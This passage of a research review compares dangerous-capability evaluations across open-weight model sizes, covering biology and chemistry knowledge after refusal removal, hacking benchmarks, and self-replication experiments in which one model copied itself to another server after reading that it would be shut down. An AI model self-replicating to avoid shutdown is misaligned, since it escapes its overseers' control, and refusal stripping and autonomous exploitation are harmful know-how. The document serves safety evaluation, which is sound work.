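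| Model | Biology before | Biology after (A / B) | Chemistry before | Chemistry after (A / B) | Cyber before | Cyber after (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 33 / 38 | 1 | 22 / 24 | 1 | 21 / 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 47 / 56 | 2 | 29 / 35 | 1 | 20 / 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 53 / 73 | 1 | 41 / 53 | 0 | 35 / 45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 66 / 82 | 27 | 51 / 65 | 11 | 46 / 54 |
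| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 68 / – | 4 | 64 / – | 3 | 54 / – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38 | 23 / – | 29 | 18 / – | 25 | 21 / – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50 | 53 / 60 | 29 | 35 / 38 | 24 | 36 / 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 | 74 / 73 | 20 | 48 / 49 | 11 | 52 / 53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16 | 78 / 81 | 11 | 58 / 61 | 13 | 59 / 62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18 | 77 / 82 | 13 | 57 / 61 | 13 | 58 / 63 |

The scores of the models as released depend mostly on how the developer trained them to refuse. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 39% of the biology requests, the 405B with 3%, and the 8B with almost none. Shanghai AI Lab, using different questions, also found that the 70B refused less than the 8B or the 405B.

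After method B, every model with 7 billion parameters or more complied with at least 98% of requests. Effective capability is WMDP accuracy multiplied by compliance, so for these models it nearly equals accuracy and flattens in the same way at the largest sizes. In biology, the 8B scored 73%, nine points below the 70B. It outscored the 405B, at 68%, only because the 405B still refused a fifth of the biology requests after method A. With full compliance, the 405B would have scored 85%, the same as its accuracy.

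FAR.AI concludes that the safety gap widens with model size, which is true between the smallest and largest models but not at every step. Under method A, the biology gap is 32 points for Llama 3.2 1B, 53 for the 8B, 34 for the Llama 3.1 70B and 65 for the 405B. The 70B's gap is small because the model already complied with many requests. In Qwen2.5, the gap is about 62 points for the 32B and 60 for the 72B. Part of the increase across the smaller Qwen sizes arises because the smallest models refused so little that there were few refusals to remove.

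The capability that remains after the removal matters more to someone seeking to misuse a model than the gap does. This remaining capability rises with model size, but most of the rise comes before 32 billion parameters in Qwen and before 70 billion in Llama.

### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying two averages assumes that knowledge and compliance are independent, but a model might comply more often on the subjects it knows best or least. The released Llama 3.1 70B has 83% accuracy and 39% compliance in biology. The product is 32%, but the share of cases in which it both complies and knows the answer could be anywhere from 22% to 39%. The assumption matters much less after refusals are removed, when the range for the 8B is 72% to 74%.

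A more serious weakness is that the two averages come from different questions. The WMDP questions are mostly harmless and have known answers, but the harmful requests have no published answers, and nobody checked whether the compliant replies were correct. FAR.AI acknowledges that the product of the two averages overstates the danger if models answer the harmful requests less accurately than the WMDP questions. Unchecked errors could also distort the comparison between sizes, because a small model may comply as readily as a large one but be wrong far more often.

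The formula also leaves out damage to the model. After method A, Llama 3.1 8B's score for answer quality on 100 trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%, while the 405B's fell only from 97% to 92%. Method B barely changed the 8B's score.

WMDP has no set score at which a model counts as dangerous, and comparison with experts doesn't provide one. Shanghai AI Lab cites a baseline of 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry, from two experts who had up to a week and no outside resources. Qwen2.5 1.5B exceeds both figures. A model that small is very unlikely to be a better guide to laboratory work than an expert, so exceeding the baseline doesn't show that a model is.

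The difference between knowledge and skill is just as clear in hacking. Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B scored 40.5%, 62.7% and 70.1% on SecEval, a set of security questions. Shanghai AI Lab found that all three scored zero on PACEbench, a test that requires a model to break into vulnerable systems.

### Biology tests that need more than recall

BioLP-Bench comes closer to practical work. The model reads a laboratory protocol containing a deliberate mistake that would make the experiment fail, and must identify the mistake in its own words. ProtocolQA also concerns failed experiments, but Shanghai AI Lab used its multiple-choice version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for several model sizes. The Qwen3 scores are with thinking mode on.

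| Model | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8.0 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.9 | 63.0 |
| Human experts | 38.4 | 79.0 |

On BioLP-Bench, only the largest Llama and Qwen2.5 models stand out. Llama 3.1 405B scored more than three times as high as the 70B, although the two were almost level on WMDP biology. This suggests that WMDP does not capture a real advantage of the largest models. Still, none of these models reached half of the expert score.

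The Llama sizes score about the same on ProtocolQA, with the 8B narrowly highest. The 8B also beat the 405B on four of the five other biology tasks that Shanghai AI Lab took from the same collection, LAB-Bench. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at molecular cloning or at recalling scientific papers. Three of those four tasks assume that the model has search tools, which the lab did not provide. At least some of the questions let the model answer that the information is insufficient, and a larger model may choose that option more often when it lacks a tool. Shanghai AI Lab did not test this explanation.

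Reasoning before answering can affect scores more than model size. On ProtocolQA, Qwen3 8B scored 29.6% without its thinking mode and 52.8% with it, compared with 46.3% for Qwen3 32B without thinking. The effect was smaller on BioLP-Bench, where the 8B with thinking still scored below the 32B without it.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) adds several harder tests, but it compares models from different families. Meta compared Code World Model, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, with gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion total parameters and 35 billion active.

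Three of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, come from SecureBio and cover practical laboratory problems. Each question lists several statements, and the model must select every correct one and no others. With four statements, a random selection is right about one time in 16. The format also magnifies small differences in accuracy per statement. If a question has six statements and errors are independent, a model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time gets 53% of the questions right, while one at 80% gets 26%.

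| Test (% correct) | Code World Model (32B) | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | Qwen3-Coder (480B) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 78.1 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 60.5 |
| WMDP chemistry | 64.6 | 73.3 | 76.5 | 65.9 | 43.3 |
| WMDP cyber (subset) | 63.6 | 61.4 | 70.5 | 69.0 | – |
| Virology (text only) | 23.8 | 40.7 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 22.0 |
| Human pathogens | 31.2 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 31.0 |
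| Molecular biology | 32.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 33.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 38.4 |
| Meta's private test of protocols | 43.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 51.0 | – |

Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are level on WMDP biology, but gpt-oss-120b leads by 13 points on the virology test with less than a third of the total parameters. That lead is barely larger than chance would explain, because Meta used 101 virology questions and each score has a margin of error of about eight points. gpt-oss-120b also leads on the other two SecureBio tests and on BioLP-Bench. A likely reason is that gpt-oss-120b reasons at length before it answers, while Maverick and Qwen3-Coder do not.

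Code World Model came last or close to last on most of the tests, but it roughly matched the human experts on all three SecureBio tests. Meta rated its risk as "moderate" because its results were comparable to or below those of models that anyone could already download. Like Meta's conclusions about Llama 3.1, this rating is about added risk rather than distance from a hazard threshold. Meta did no worst-case fine-tuning because it reasoned that a likely misuser would not be an expert in developing language models. However, a non-expert could still download a version that an expert had retrained.

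There appear to be no public Virology Capabilities Test results covering several sizes within one generation of Llama, Gemma, Qwen or gpt-oss. For gpt-oss, the evidence is again about the 120B, which OpenAI tested on a version of the virology questions that includes images. It scored above the average human baseline of 40% and below o3. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, ahead of 94% of expert virologists. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High capability threshold in biology, so outscoring most experts on this test is not enough to show that a model has reached that threshold.

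Newer open-weight models score higher still. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on an updated, text-only virology test. Experts scored 21.1% on this test, while GLM-5.2 led the models with 56.4% and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%. On human pathogens, all 13 models beat the expert reference of 31%, and the top five were within one point of each other.

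Reflection also ran a small study with people, and its results look very different from the test scores. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a model that scored 60% on the human-pathogen test. An expert graded the plans, but nobody carried them out. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

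Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The many zeros show that a model can beat experts on a knowledge test while most beginners using it still can't produce a usable plan. But the study had no group without a model, so it can't measure uplift directly, and ten people per model are too few to show how common a result like the 56 would be. Meta's weapons study of Llama 3.1, which had such a group, also found no significant uplift.

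### Shanghai AI Lab's risk zones

Unlike most evaluators, Shanghai AI Lab attached numbers to its results. It places models in a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone that requires stronger safeguards, or a red zone in which development or release should stop. The yellow line is an early warning, closer to Google's alert threshold than to a hazard threshold.

For each subject, the lab averages several results into a safety score, where a lower score means higher risk. The hazardous biology score averages the error rate on WMDP, the error rate on predicting which proteins are toxic, and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. The lab set the yellow line by applying the same formula to target values of the expert score on WMDP, 80% accuracy on toxicity, and 80% for both refusal rates, which gives (39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 4, or about 55%. The chemistry score is calculated similarly,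 with five components. The protocols score averages only the error rates on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA.

The lab says that it cannot rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry. Applying its formulas to its published results gives these scores by size:

| Model | Protocols (yellow below 41) | Hazardous biology (yellow below 55) | Hazardous chemistry (yellow below 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
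| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 64 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78 | 35 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 | 48 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 35 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 78 | 28 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71 | 32 | 40 |
| Qwen3 8B | 68 | 30 | 39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59 | 21 | 35 |

All eight models are in the green zone for protocols. Only Llama 3.1 8B is in the green zone for hazardous biology and chemistry, where Llama 3.1 70B looks riskier than Llama 3.1 405B.

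Refusals account for much of this pattern, and they offer little protection in a model that anyone can retrain. If Llama 3.1 8B never refused, its biology score would fall from 64% to 20%, far into the yellow zone. Dropping refusals from both the scores and the line is more useful, and makes the biology line an average error rate of about 30%. Llama 3.1 8B stays on the green side at 40%, and Qwen2.5 7B barely does at 31%. The 32B, 70B, 72B and 405B models all fall below the line, with error rates between 18% and 21%.

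On knowledge alone, the line falls between the 7B or 8B models and the 32B models, rather than immediately below the largest size. A year's progress erased that distinction, since Qwen3 8B has the same 18% error rate as Qwen2.5 72B. In chemistry, none of the eight models crosses the line once refusals are left out, so their yellow ratings there come entirely from answering harmful requests.

The 80% target for toxicity is provisional, and Shanghai AI Lab describes its yellow lines as only a preliminary reference until someone does more detailed threat modeling. The lab also tested the models with little elicitation, so their true error rates may be lower.

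The lab has not updated the comparison. In version 1.5 of the report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models but did not repeat the biology and chemistry tests. They also tested only one open-weight size from each family, such as Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B.

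## Independent hacking tests across sizes

A model can know a lot about hacking and still be unable to break into a computer, so outside researchers have given open-weight models a command line and a target and counted how often they succeed. Only a few of these tests include several sizes from one generation. In those, larger models usually solve more of the easy challenges, but no size solves many of the hard ones. In one test with a tight spending limit, the smaller model did much better.

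### Cybench in 2024

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional competitions. It rates the difficulty of each by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. A model had one attempt per challenge and at most 15 turns, and could see only its last three responses and their results.

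The eight models included Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B, released that July. Comparing the two therefore reflects three months of other improvements as well as the difference in size. In a second mode, the researchers added questions that lead toward the flag, such as which file contains the account credentials.

| Measure | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved without guidance | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
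| Challenges solved with guiding questions | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 6 of 40 (15.0%) |
| Average share of guiding questions answered correctly | 8.2% | 20.5% |

The 405B's lead of one challenge is no evidence that it is better at hacking. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.6% to 17% for the 70B and from 1.6% to 20% for the 405B. If the results are independent, the 405B would have needed to solve nine challenges to the 70B's two for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Even a gap as large as the one between six and three would appear in about 48% of experiments with two equally good models.

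The guiding questions are more informative because they give partial credit. Because each score lies between 0 and 1, the average scores limit the standard error of the 12-point lead to about 7.7 points. The lead is therefore at least 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold of two. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench*, a separate compilation of the results, shows a narrower partial-credit lead, 14.3% to 6.8%.

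Without guidance, neither Llama model solved any challenge that had taken the first human team to solve it more than nine minutes. The best of the eight models solved none that had taken more than 11 minutes, so both Llama sizes were far below professional skill.

### Practice machines

*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis, tested models on nine easy practice machines from Hack The Box. Most of the machines had a known flaw that an attacker can exploit with Metasploit, a standard hacking toolkit. In Meta's own attack test, reported by Wan and colleagues, the scaffolding did not let the models use such tools interactively, and every exploit failed. Heckel's scaffolding did, and the 405B model got into five of the nine machines at least once.

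| Result in 27 attempts (three per machine) | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large 2 (123B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained access | 8 | 15 | 17 |
| Retrieved the administrator's file | 3 | 8 | 11 |

Mistral Large 2 did better than the 405B with less than a third of the parameters. Three attempts on one machine are not independent, so comparing the models machine by machine is safer. Mistral gained access more often on six machines, and the two models tied on the other three. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. The difference is probably real, at least with this scaffolding, which is a reason not to rank models from different developers by parameter count.

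In Heckel's preliminary trials on three of the easiest machines, Mistral's 12-billion-parameter Nemo and two modified versions of Llama 3 8B managed no meaningful attack. The 405B model succeeded in four of nine attempts on the same machines. The small models mostly failed before any hacking began. Nemo could not keep to the required command format, and the 8B models tried to scan far too many addresses. One of the 8B models also refused several times. Heckel ran all three small models in compressed form, which may have weakened them further. Heckel did not test a 70B model.

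### Three sizes of Llama 3.1

Unlike *Cybench* and Heckel's thesis, *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) compares model sizes within one generation, testing Llama 3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B. Its 15 challenges cover every category in ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods, and they are new, so the models cannot have memorized the solutions. In its tests, the larger models generally did better than the smaller ones.

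The testers ran each combination of model and challenge at least ten times per setup and kept the best setup for each. They counted a challenge as within a model's ability if any attempt succeeded. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but the result depends on the number of runs, which varied from 10 to 228. A model with a 2% chance of success per run has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 runs and a 99% chance in 228. Unequal numbers of runs could therefore create or hide a difference between two model sizes.

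The 405B's success rate also varied markedly depending on whether it had to write commands in XML, Markdown or JSON. GPT-4o did 25 points better with XML than with JSON. A test that uses one format for every model, as most do, may partly measure how well each model handles that format.

### Qwen on larger sets of challenges

The largest comparisons across model sizes come from Zhuo and colleagues, who tested the released Qwen models before training them to hack. Every model had the same scaffolding and up to 40 turns. The table gives the number of challenges solved. One of the two papers describes the Qwen2.5 models as the general versions, and the other describes them as the programming versions.

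| Challenges | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school level (91) | 38 | 55 | 60 | 31 | 40 | 62 |
| University level (192) | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Professional level, from *Cybench* (40) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only the high-school challenges show a clear difference between model sizes. If the results are independent, the 22-challenge gap between Qwen3 8B and 32B would arise by chance about once in a thousand experiments. Most of that gap lies between the 8B and the 14B. The 14B solved only five fewer challenges than the 32B, which could easily be chance. In Qwen2.5, by contrast, the large gain comes between 14B and 32B.

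Qwen3 14B solved five of the professional challenges, and Qwen3 32B solved two. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 43% of experiments, so the result does not show that the smaller model is better.

Zhuo and colleagues also ran the two larger Qwen3 models on 658 other challenges. The 14B solved 12.9% and the 32B 17.2%, a gap that chance would produce only about 3% of the time. The gap varied widely by subject. In cryptography, the 32B solved 21.9% and the 14B 14.0%, but in binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs), each model solved three of 163 challenges (1.8%).

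The researchers then repeated the test with published solution notes in the prompt. They found notes for only 23% of the challenges, yet the 14B's score rose to 21.1%, above the 32B's score without notes. Real targets do not come with solutions, but published exploits for known flaws play a similar role. Such material may help an attacker more than using a model twice the size would.

### DeepSeek V4 under a spending limit

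DeepSeek V4 comes in a smaller version, Flash, and a larger one, Pro. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested both on *Cybench* challenges, three times each, with a spending limit on each run.

| Model | Limit per run | Success rate | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 145 |
| V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 96 |
| V4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | 21 |

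The middle row comes from the same runs as the top one. The researchers counted a run as failed once it had cost more than $0.80.

With nearly equal spending limits, Flash led Pro by 32 points, or about three standard errors. Neither chance nor greater skill is a likely explanation. Pro's tool calls each cost about ten times as much as Flash's, so Pro reached its limit after far fewer actions. Kassianik and colleagues warn that this limit was too low to show how well Pro would do with a higher one.

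In a separate test of defensive work, both models had $2.10 to search security logs and reconstruct an attack. Pro earned 77.8% of the points and Flash 73.0%. With only 31 questions, that lead is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that Flash is the stronger model with a larger budget.

Other pairs in the study differ in both size and generation. At a limit of $2.10, GLM-5.2 solved 73.5% and the older GLM-4.7 Flash 25.6%. Qwen 3.7 Max solved 71.8% and the older Qwen 3.5 Flash 35.9%.

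These scores are far above those of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B solved 7.5% of almost the same challenges. Better models and scaffolding account for much of the rise. Some of the rise may come from memorization, since the challenges have been public for years and many players post their solutions. Memorization could also exaggerate the effect of size. When Kassianik and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models the defensive questions without giving them the logs, the largest, Sol, still earned 50.5% of the points, while the smaller Terra and Luna earned 18.4% and 13.1%.

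Refusals can distort the comparison by making a model look less capable than it is. On the hacking challenges, Sol at first scored 9.4%, far below Terra and Luna, because it refused nine times out of ten. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol scored 87.2%, slightly ahead of Terra and well ahead of Luna. The researchers caution that other things may have changed between the runs. Neither DeepSeek model refused any of the challenges.

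### Which sizes outsiders have tested

| Generation | Sizes tested | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B, 14B, 32B | 323 |
| Qwen3 | 8B, 14B, 32B | 323 |
| Qwen3 | 14B, 32B | 658 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Flash, Pro | 39 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 8 |
| gpt-oss | 20B (dropped after early trials) | – |

The Qwen comparisons stop at 32B, so they leave out the largest model in each generation (72B in Qwen2.5 and 235B in Qwen3). They show how hacking ability changes among models that fit on one or two GPUs, but not how far ahead the largest models are.

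The last three rows come from *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026). McGrath, who works at the security firm TrustedSec, gave each model 100 attempts at each of eight hacking challenges in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web store used for security training. With that many attempts, a difference of about 14 percentage points between two models on a single challenge is larger than chance would normally produce. But the results don't show how a model would do on other challenges, and all the models already knew Juice Shop from their training.

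McGrath began with 21 candidate models and finished with six, which do not allow a proper comparison by size. The three Qwen models, for example, have 27, 30 and 32 billion parameters. McGrath dropped gpt-oss-20b, along with a 14B and a 3B model from other developers, because they did not produce reliable tool calls. Dropping the 20B is weak evidence about its hacking ability, because someone determined to use it would fix the tool calls first. McGrath deliberately kept the tool descriptions to a line or so, and expects that better ones would raise scores, particularly for models that get the format wrong.

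Researchers often test only the strongest models. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) covers 240 challenges, enough to detect moderate differences between sizes. It includes GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max but none of their smaller versions, because the researchers wanted models "among the strongest available". McGrath cites a survey of research on hacking with language models in which only about a quarter of the papers covered local or small models.

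### The top of the open-weight range

Governments and research groups have focused on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

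AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. Their difficulty ranges from suitable for people with some technical background to suitable for experts with more than ten years' experience, and a model had five attempts at each. The second kind was the cyber range. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

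| Open-weight model | On narrow tasks, comparable to | On "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier |

Both models lagged further behind on the long attack than on the narrow tasks. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also did little to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

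In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the lag in hacking was six to seven months. This is within AISI's range, so the two estimates do not show that the gap has grown. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability when progress is uneven. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI does not assume that open-weight models will match them on the same schedule.

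The best open-weight models can already do hacking work that matters outside a test. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between the publication of a Firefox security fix and its arrival on users' machines. The model turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

None of this work compares model sizes. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the open-weight model most capable of hacking at its release, and it planned to test Kimi K3 for the same reason. Reflection AI had the security company Irregular evaluate the hacking ability of Beam, which has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token. Beam is Reflection AI's first open-weight model, so there is no smaller one in its family to compare it with.

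The lag for the best models cannot be assumed to apply to smaller ones. If V4-Pro is five months behind on narrow tasks, V4 Flash might be six months behind or eighteen. *Beyond Success Rate* suggests that the size of the lag depends partly on the budget. It also depends on which provider hosts the model, because prices differ. AISI estimates that a range run of 100 million tokens with V4-Pro would cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices. Kassianik and colleagues, who used other providers, recorded an average of $0.57 for runs of only 21 tool calls. At DeepSeek's prices, the budget might have been large enough for Pro to overtake Flash.

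### Why long operations may separate sizes more

Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If an attack has 32 steps, like "The Last Ones", and any failure ends it, a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes 72% of its attacks, and one that succeeds 95% of the time completes 19%. A set of 70 single-step tasks could easily miss the four-point difference between these models.

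The calculation assumes that the model can't retry a failed step. With three independent tries at every step, the 95% model would complete more than 99% of its attacks, and the gap between sizes would nearly disappear. The gap in a long attack should therefore depend heavily on whether the smaller model notices its mistakes and tries something different. It should also depend on the target. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so failed attempts do little harm. On a defended network, a failed step may alert someone, which would put the less reliable model at a greater disadvantage.

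Long attacks also require abilities that short tasks barely test, such as keeping to a plan and remembering what earlier commands revealed. On ordinary benchmarks, the smaller Gemma 4 and gpt-oss models fall further behind their larger counterparts on work with many steps than on short coding problems. AISI notes that when a model stalls on a range, the record of its progress does not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long attack. The distinction matters for small models because better scaffolding might supply a plan and a memory but not the missing skill.

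A long test does not distinguish between model sizes, however, if they all fail it. In *Cybench*, the 405B model led the 70B model by 12 points on the guiding questions but by only 2.5 points on whole challenges, because neither could finish more than a few. The Qwen models show the same effect on university-level challenges. Long operations therefore reveal differences best when at least one size can get most of the way through.

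GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model that AISI tested in July, did not reach that stage. AISI ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", and on average GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. Counting completed steps could still show whether one model size gets further than another. At DeepSeek's prices, ten runs of V4-Pro would cost about $12, and ten runs of Flash should cost less.

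## Self-replication experiments across sizes

In the published experiments, larger models usually copied themselves onto another machine more often than smaller ones of the same generation. This could be expected from the results on long attacks, which also separate models by size, because self-replication requires a long chain of steps too. But in 2025 a 32B model succeeded in 70% of its trials, and in 2026 a 27B model did at least as well as a 122B one on a test that required breaking into the target first. The results also depend on how much of the job the researchers had already done for the model.

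### Fudan University's two studies

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first successes in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B a command line and told each to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device. A trial succeeded if a second copy of the model and its scaffolding was running at the end and did not depend on the first. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time. The test does not measure the effect of size, because the two models are almost the same size.

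Neither model refused in any trial. In three trials, Llama did not find a way to make a copy, sometimes because it did not account for the copy needing its own language model. One system ended its run by shutting down its own model server over a suspected software conflict.

Three months later, the same team tested 32 models from nine families in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. This time the copy had to run in a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a second machine. The model had to log in with credentials the researchers supplied, transfer its weights and scaffolding, install missing software, and start the copy. A tester then sent the copy a greeting to see whether it replied. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials.

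The models included all three sizes of Gemma 2, two of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen2.5. The researchers charted most of their results without stating the numbers. The table gives the numbers that their text states or implies, and includes two Mistral models for comparison.

| Model | Successful trials | Milestones passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30% | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | At least 70% | – |
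| Llama 3.1 8B | – | At most 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 3.6 times as many as the 8B |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 4.7 times as many as the 8B |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 0% | – |
| Mistral Large, November 2024 (123B) | 70% | – |

The figure for Qwen2.5 72B follows from the researchers' remark that it had the highest success rate. The 21% for Llama 3.1 8B is an upper limit, because Llama 3.3 70B passed 4.7 times as many milestones and cannot have passed more than 100% of them. The text gives no success rate or milestone score for Gemma 2 at any size.

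The researchers write that the success rate rose from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. This comparison mixes families, because the study's only 123B models are from Mistral and none of its Mistral models has 14 billion parameters. The 10% figure also conflicts with the 30% for Qwen2.5 14B, unless the 10% refers to Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion parameters.

Within families, the evidence for a size effect is strong only when the sizes are far apart. Mistral Large succeeded seven times and Nemo never did. Chance would produce this gap in about 0.3% of experiments, but Mistral Large is also four months newer. Qwen2.5 32B succeeded seven times and the 14B three times, a gap that chance would produce about 18% of the time. The 32B needed 5.5 fewer steps on average than the 72B, and the researchers suggest that these two models are similarly capable despite their sizes.

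The time limits may have slightly exaggerated the effect of size. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours per trial, and the others had 40 minutes. The researchers based the limits mainly on how long the files take to transfer, but a smaller model that makes more mistakes also needs more time to recover from them.

General ability was a good predictor of success. The correlation between a model's success rate and its average score on LiveBench, a set of ordinary benchmarks, was 0.694, so LiveBench scores account for about half of the variation in success rates. No model with an average below 39 succeeded, but that cutoff is approximate, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten trials about 11% of the time. If general ability matters more than parameter count, the smallest model that can copy itself should get smaller with each generation.

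The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 72B in harder scenarios, for which they report successes but no success rates. In one, the model read that its operators would shut it down and replace it, and it copied itself to another server. They describe this as replication without explicit instruction, but they had told the model to keep the system running during the upgrade, and copying itself is one way to follow that instruction. They did not run these experiments on other sizes.

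### Why developers' tests found so little

Developers had reported much weaker results. Google's Gemini 1.0 models completed none of its self-proliferation tasks, Gemma 2 27B later did no better, and OpenAI's o1 failed the main tasks in OpenAI's suite. The Fudan researchers think the developers did not elicit enough of their models' capabilities, but they could not check this because the developers had not published enough about their scaffolding.

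Elicitation probably explains part of the difference. At every step, the Fudan scaffolding prompts the model to state what it understands, what is missing and what it has learned, then plan three steps ahead. The paper describes this as a generic design with nothing specific to dangerous capabilities, while Fudan University's project page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, presents it as a new technique for drawing out as much ability as possible. Both descriptions can be true, since prompts that improve planning help with most long tasks.

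The tasks also differed, as the Fudan researchers' own comparison makes clear.

| | Fudan, March 2025 | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining access | Log in to a local service | Google's cloud | Authentication through a Bitcoin wallet | Amazon's cloud |
| Model to install | Itself | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-J |
| Agent program to install | Its own | An open-source web-browsing agent | None | One it writes itself |

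The Fudan researchers argue that their task is the more worrying one because a full copy can copy itself again, which an installed Mistral 7B cannot. This is a fair point about the consequences, but it doesn't make the task harder. The system could read how it had been set up, because its own folder held its weights and the scripts that start the model. The researchers had removed some entries from the list of required software, and the model had to notice what was missing. By contrast, a developer's test that asks for a payment system or a new agent program requires the model to build something without a working example.

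The criteria for success also differed. In Fudan's study, a copy counted as a success if its processes were running and it answered the greeting. OpenAI read through the runs that had passed its automatic checks and counted them as failures because o1 had left major parts of each task unfinished, for example by installing an easier model than the one requested.

The Fudan researchers rank all 32 of their models below o1, so a difference in ability can't explain why their results disagree with OpenAI's. The results are compatible if the 2024 models could copy themselves to a machine that someone had opened for them but could not obtain a machine, or the money to rent one, on their own. The Fudan team treats acquiring resources as a separate ability, while Google and METR include it in the replication loop in their threat models.

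### What counts as self-replication

People who disagree about whether AI can replicate itself often have different achievements in mind. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, propose a scale with six levels:

| Level | Achievement |
|---|---|
| 0 | Copying a file |
| 1 | Starting a new process on the same machine |
| 2 | Copying to a neighboring container or virtual machine |
| 3 | Transferring to a remote machine |
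| 4 | Spreading through a network |
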